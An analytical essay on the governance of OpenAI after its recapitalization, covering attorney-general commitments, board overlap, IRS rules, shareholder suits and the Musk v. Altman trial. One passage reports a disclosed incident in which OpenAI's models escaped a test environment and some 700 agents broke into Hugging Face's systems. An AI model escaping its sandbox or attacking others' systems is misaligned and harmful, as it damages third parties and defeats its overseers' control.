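OpenAI's promise to stay in California appears to benefit the state's economy, and the preamble emphasizes jobs and tax revenue. The promise also helps Bonta keep his authority over OpenAI, because his authority over a Delaware charity depends on its presence in California. OpenAI can still move if its directors' duties or its mission require it.

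**Information and support.** Senior staff of OpenAI Group must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee must be available to meet it twice a year. The company must give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff, research and technology the Foundation reasonably needs. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.

OpenAI Group must publish a report at least once a year that shows its progress toward the mission. Mittendorf had cautioned that tax forms were a poor guide to that progress, and the report could supply some of what they leave out. But OpenAI writes the report itself, and the memorandum doesn't set measures of progress or require an outside audit.

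### How good the bargain was

Bonta said the concessions would ensure that OpenAI used its charitable assets for their intended purpose. That is a fair claim if the final plan is compared with the one from December 2024, which would have ended the nonprofit's control. Whitmer opposed both versions but thought the final one was clearly better.

It looks worse compared with the structure OpenAI already had, in which the nonprofit managed the whole business and could in principle order it to do anything. Now the Foundation chooses the directors and makes the final decisions on safety, but it no longer directly controls the rest of the business. Whitmer also objected to a change in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology were supposed to end once OpenAI built AGI, which would have left AGI to the nonprofit. They now last until 2032 and cover AGI. He called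 this a "poignant loss" for the public. The memorandum doesn't mention Microsoft.

Critics' more basic objection was that the nonprofit's powers meant little if the same people ran both organisations. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman, co-president of Public Citizen, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" and saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. Weissman's claim overlooks the board's dismissal of Altman in November 2023, although Altman's reinstatement within days lends his view some support. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation saw "a bazillion conflicts of interest" in the shared boards.

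The terms do little about the overlap between the two boards. Directors who sit on both must take annual training on their duties, which OpenAI Group's compliance officer helps provide. Most of the company's directors must be independent, but the company's board decides who qualifies. When the Foundation's directors decide whether to remove a company director or block a sale, nearly all of them are judging themselves or their own decisions.

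OpenAI answered that commercial success pays for the charity. In May it had told Bonta that keeping the company under the nonprofit would make charitable funding "commensurate with the PBC's revenues and profits" (the PBC is the public benefit corporation). That is a reasonable reply to people who worry that the charity will get too little money, but it doesn't answer Weissman, and it points to another conflict. Because the Foundation's wealth consists mostly of OpenAI shares, halting an important release could cost it billions of dollars that it might have given away. Even a director with no tie to the company would feel pressure not to halt it. The safety rule helps because the Foundation is a stockholder, so the company's directors may not weigh its financial interest either.

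In Public Citizen's September 2025 *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, Weissman asked them to reject the plan, or at least to make OpenAI pay independent charities for the removal of the profit caps. Otherwise, he argued, the nonprofit would act as a corporate foundation that promoted the company's interests. Neither state required this payment, which would have separated the money from the business, as in the Blue Cross conversion. It would also have left the nonprofit with less money of its own, though not necessarily with less control.

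The public has little information for judging the price. The memorandum contains no valuation of the rights the nonprofit surrendered and no mention of its 26 percent stake. Bonta agreed not to object after relying on information from OpenAI, including that the deal was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" for the nonprofit. Jennings had Moelis examine the transaction, but her announcement contains none of the bank's figures. Both offices may have checked the price carefully, but outsiders have to rely on their judgment about whether $130 billion was enough.

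I think the two states did well on control and safety, where a lawsuit could have taken years and ended like *Oberly*.

The attorneys general obtained much less on money, at least that anyone can verify. But the memorandum leaves older disputes open, because it does not settle either side's rights over any other transaction. Bonta therefore never accepted that the 2019 transfer of the nonprofit's technology was lawful or fairly priced.

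## How the obligations can be enforced, and by whom

Bonta can still sue over the 2019 transfer, but his time will probably run out in 2029, because Section 12596 of California's Government Code gives the attorney general ten years to bring a case over charitable property. Most other people cannot sue OpenAI over its charitable duties because they lack standing, the legal right to bring a particular claim. Courts grant standing sparingly in charity cases to keep strangers from harassing charities with lawsuits.

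### The attorneys general

If OpenAI breaks a promise in the California memorandum, Bonta can ask a court to order it to comply. He can also sue for breach of charitable trust, which doesn't depend on the memorandum, and ask the court to order misused assets returned to the charity. Jennings can sue in Delaware on behalf of the nonprofit's beneficiaries.

Bonta may also be able to have directors removed. Section 5223 of California's Corporations Code allows only a director, a sufficient number of a charity's members or the attorney general to ask a court to remove a director. OpenAI (2026) cited this rule in a court filing on 10 April to explain why Musk could not seek Altman's removal, but by the same reasoning Bonta could. OpenAI might still object that California's rule does not apply, because its nonprofit is a Delaware corporation and the memorandum leaves the directors' duties to Delaware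 law.

The two offices would find the recapitalization itself hardest to challenge, because they let it go ahead after a long review. OpenAI argued in the same filing that unwinding the deal would disrupt the plans of everyone who had relied on it. That argument gets stronger with each new investor, but it is much weaker against a suit over the 2019 transfer or a broken safety commitment.

### The Internal Revenue Service

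The IRS can tax an insider who receives more from a charity than he gives in return. He owes a tax of 25 percent of the excess and has to pay the excess back. If he doesn't pay it back in time, he owes a further tax of 200 percent of the excess.

Critics of OpenAI point to deals that might involve excess benefits. According to their *OpenAI Report Card*, published in October 2026, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip maker Cerebras about two months after the California memorandum. Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all owned shares in Cerebras. The critics call this self-dealing, but a conflict of interest alone is not an excess benefit. The IRS would have to prove that OpenAI overpaid and that the excess reached the insiders.

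It would also have to show that the rules apply to OpenAI's business as well as to the Foundation. The rules cover companies that a charity controls, and generally define control as owning more than half of the stock by vote or value. The Foundation owns only about 26 percent of the business but appoints its directors, so lawyers could argue either that the Foundation controls it or that it doesn't.

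The IRS can also revoke a charity's tax exemption. Revocation would hurt the Foundation more than anyone who had misused its assets, and it would not recover those assets or replace a director. Outsiders can send the IRS a complaint but can't make it act, and because tax information is confidential, they may never learn whether it did.

### The Foundation's directors and the company's shareholders

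The Foundation's directors have the fastest remedies because they don't need a court. They can replace the company's directors, and their Safety and Security Committee can stop a release. According to Not For Private Gain, committee chair Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and had met no resistance. Requests for more information had also delayed other models.

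These delays are some evidence against Lévesque's conclusion in *Public Good or Private Gain?* (2026) that the leading AI companies choose money over mission whenever the two are in tension. But OpenAI has not said which models the committee delayed or why, so it is hard to tell whether the delays cost the company any money.

The main obstacle to enforcement is the overlap between the nonprofit's board and the company's. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, also head companies that are significant OpenAI customers. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". If the other directors share his view, they are unlikely to use their powers often.

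Shareholders of a public benefit corporation can sue in Delaware if its directors fail to balance profit against the public benefit. While the company is unlisted, the plaintiffs must together own at least 2 percent of its shares, which is about $17 billion at OpenAI's 2026 valuation of $852 billion. Few investors own that much, and those who do have little reason to sue directors for favoring profit. The Foundation owns enough shares to sue, but it can more easily replace the directors.

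### Donors and the public: *Musk v. Altman*

The nonprofit is meant to benefit all of humanity, but that doesn't give any individual the right to sue. People who think OpenAI has betrayed its mission can complain to an attorney general, or ask California's attorney general for permission to sue in the state's name. Donors have a better chance of being allowed to sue, and Musk's lawsuit tested the extent of that advantage.

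Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020. OpenAI argued that a donor had no standing to enforce a charitable trust. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the federal court in Oakland rejected that argument in January 2026 in her *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (available on FindLaw). She relied on *Holt*, a 1964 case in which California's Supreme Court allowed people with a "special interest" in a charitable trust to sue alongside the attorney general. In 2005, a California appeals court let a donor sue because UCLA had not hired a qualified person for a professorship the donor had endowed.

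Some of Musk's money passed through donor-advised funds, the accounts Mittendorf has often written about. The funds legally owned the money once he paid it in, so OpenAI argued that he had given up any interest in it. The judge disagreed, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*.

Musk could therefore sue over his own gifts, but not on the nonprofit's behalf. The judge had already dismissed three claims made on its behalf, which lawyers call derivative claims. This limit became a problem when Musk had to say who should receive any money he won. In January 2026 he asked for more than $100 billion for himself, which would come from the nonprofit he accused OpenAI's leaders of looting. In April he asked instead for the gains to go to the nonprofit, and for the court to undo the recapitalization and remove Altman and Brockman. OpenAI replied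 that Musk had no standing to seek money for the nonprofit because such a claim was derivative.

It was also unclear whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust. The judge called this question a "toss-up" when she refused to block OpenAI's conversion in March 2025, Local News Matters reported, but she agreed that using the public's money to turn a nonprofit into a for-profit causes "significant and irreparable harm". At the trial, OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy said that the money had come with no conditions, according to Michigan Public (2026).

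Musk's lawyers had obtained documents that would interest any attorney general. In 2019, OpenAI had moved "substantially all" of the nonprofit's intellectual property, and all its employees, to the for-profit subsidiary. In private notes from 2017, Brockman wrote that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit" from Musk by converting it without him. In 2022, Altman sent Microsoft a restructuring plan that aimed to take away the nonprofit's formal control to "mitigate private benefit risk", apparently because OpenAI's leaders worried that the business was becoming too commercial for a charity to control.

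The trial began on 27 April 2026, and a jury of nine heard three claims: breach of charitable trust, unjust enrichment, and aiding the breach, the last against Microsoft. On 18 May the jurors rejected all three in less than two hours. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) explains that they stopped at the first question on the verdict form, which was whether Musk had sued in time.

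Musk had three years to bring the charitable trust claim and sued in August 2024, so any knowledge of the breach before August 2021 counted against him. He argued that the breach was not complete, or that he did not know of it, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023. OpenAI answered that the for-profit had existed since 2019. Altman had sent Musk draft terms for it in 2018, and in September 2020 Musk wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". Musk had a partial answer, because there was no evidence that Altman had told him how high the profit cap was or how much the nonprofit had transferred, but the jurors unanimously found against him.

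The jury was only advisory, so Gonzalez Rogers could have decided differently, but she accepted its verdict immediately and dismissed the claims as untimely. Musk announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026). Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging* reported that his lead lawyer, Steven Molo, planned to ask permission to appeal before the court dealt with Musk's remaining claims. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). When Musk learned enough to sue is a question of fact, and appeals courts seldom overturn findings of fact.

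OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, called the verdict "substantive" rather than technical. It was a real defeat for Musk, but the jurors did not decide whether OpenAI had wronged the charity. Musk wrote that the judge had handed out "a free license to loot charities" to anyone who could keep it quiet for a few years, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) reported. He exaggerated, since California's attorney general has ten years to sue and, because he was not a party to the case, is not bound by the verdict. Murray and Andhov (2026), in *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, concluded more modestly that it is hard to rely on private individuals to enforce nonprofit rules. Musk could afford a lawsuit that almost no other donor could, but he also ran a competing AI company, and OpenAI used this throughout to question his motives.

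### The first year under the agreements

On 9 September 2026, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board but not the company's. His appointment met the requirement for a second director who sits only on the Foundation's board, about six weeks before the deadline. The Foundation's other nine directors, out of eleven, still sat on both boards. The *OpenAI Report Card* called the appointment the "bare minimum" and suggested it might be a public relations move. But OpenAI chose someone with a background in AI safety, which the agreements didn't require.

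The critics' suspicion came from an incident OpenAI disclosed in July. Its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain's September update, written before Christiano's appointment, described the incident at length. About 700 AI agents took part in the attack. In June, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". The company then took a week to realise that its own models were behind the attack.

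The campaign rated three of OpenAI's commitments "potentially noncompliant", which is well short of a proven breach. One was the rule that the company's directors consider only the mission when they decide on safety. A breach of this rule would be hard to prove, because careless testing by employees doesn't show that directors were thinking about profit. Bonta would need minutes or testimony, which he has the power to demand.

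Another was the promise to give the Foundation the staff and resources it needs. The support agreement is secret, but by September the Foundation had no chief executive and no publicly known staff for overseeing the company. The third was the requirement that most of the company's directors be independent. Altman is the only director who works for the company, so OpenAI complies if "independent" only means not employed by the company, but not if business ties also count.

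Not For Private Gain could only presume that OpenAI had complied with many of the other terms, because nothing about them was public. OpenAI's first annual report on the mission was due soon but had not yet been published.

The *OpenAI Report Card* also accuses OpenAI of removing safety from its mission. The nonprofit dropped the word "safely" from its tax form, but the purpose in its certificate had not included the word since 2020. Not For Private Gain, a critic of the company, rated the promise to keep the mission unchanged as fulfilled.

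OpenAI responded to the Hugging Face incident by promising new safeguards and slowing its training of new models. It also said the Safety and Security Committee would oversee its investigation. The California attorney general's office announced an investigation of its own. It had already confirmed an ongoing investigation into OpenAI in reply to a public records request, according to *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Bracy, 2026). This shows that Bonta's office did not consider its work finished when it signed the memorandum, although an investigation is not a finding of breach.

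### The consumer protection inquiry

In June 2026, 42 state attorneys general opened a separate investigation of OpenAI (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*). New York's attorney general demanded records on advertising, health data, the treatment of minors and how OpenAI keeps people using its products. OpenAI said it was cooperating and took the concerns "seriously".

This inquiry is about consumer protection, and it could have happened even if OpenAI had never been a charity. Any state can enforce its consumer laws against a company that sells to its residents. It can seek penalties, refunds and changes to the product, but those laws don't let it return assets to the Foundation or remove the Foundation's directors. Charity oversight falls mainly to Delaware and California. Evidence from the inquiry could still matter to those two states, because their attorneys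 general, Jennings and Bonta, had already told OpenAI that its charitable mission required it to deploy its products safely.

### What a stock market listing would change

By June 2026, OpenAI had filed confidentially for an initial public offering. Bracy and her co-author Orson Aguilar pointed out that the Foundation could sell its entire 26 percent stake and still choose the company's board, because its control comes from its Class N shares.

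They presented this as a risk to investors, whose company would answer to a charity with no financial interest in the share price. But this could help the mission, because the Foundation would have cash for grants and would no longer lose billions of dollars by halting a dangerous model. It would also give up any further gains from the company's growth.

The Class N shares would protect the mission only if their powers survived the listing, and Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm that they would. Investors may want those powers weakened before they buy. The Foundation would have to consent to such a change and notify Attorney General Bonta first.

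A listing would also make it far easier for shareholders to sue. Under Delaware law, shareholders of a listed public benefit corporation can sue over its balancing duty if they hold at least 2 percent of its shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. For OpenAI, the threshold would fall from about $17 billion to $2 million. A small fund that cared about the mission could then sue, but so could one that thought the directors were giving up too much profit. The second fund would have a weak case on safety decisions, where only the mission counts.

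Bracy and Aguilar belong to EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labour and philanthropic organisations. The coalition asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of stock markets, to make OpenAI disclose the risks in its governance before it sells shares. The SEC's job is to protect investors rather than a charity's beneficiaries, but both groups need much of the same information. If the SEC required OpenAI to publish its contract with the Safety and Security Committee, the public could see which decisions the committee can block.
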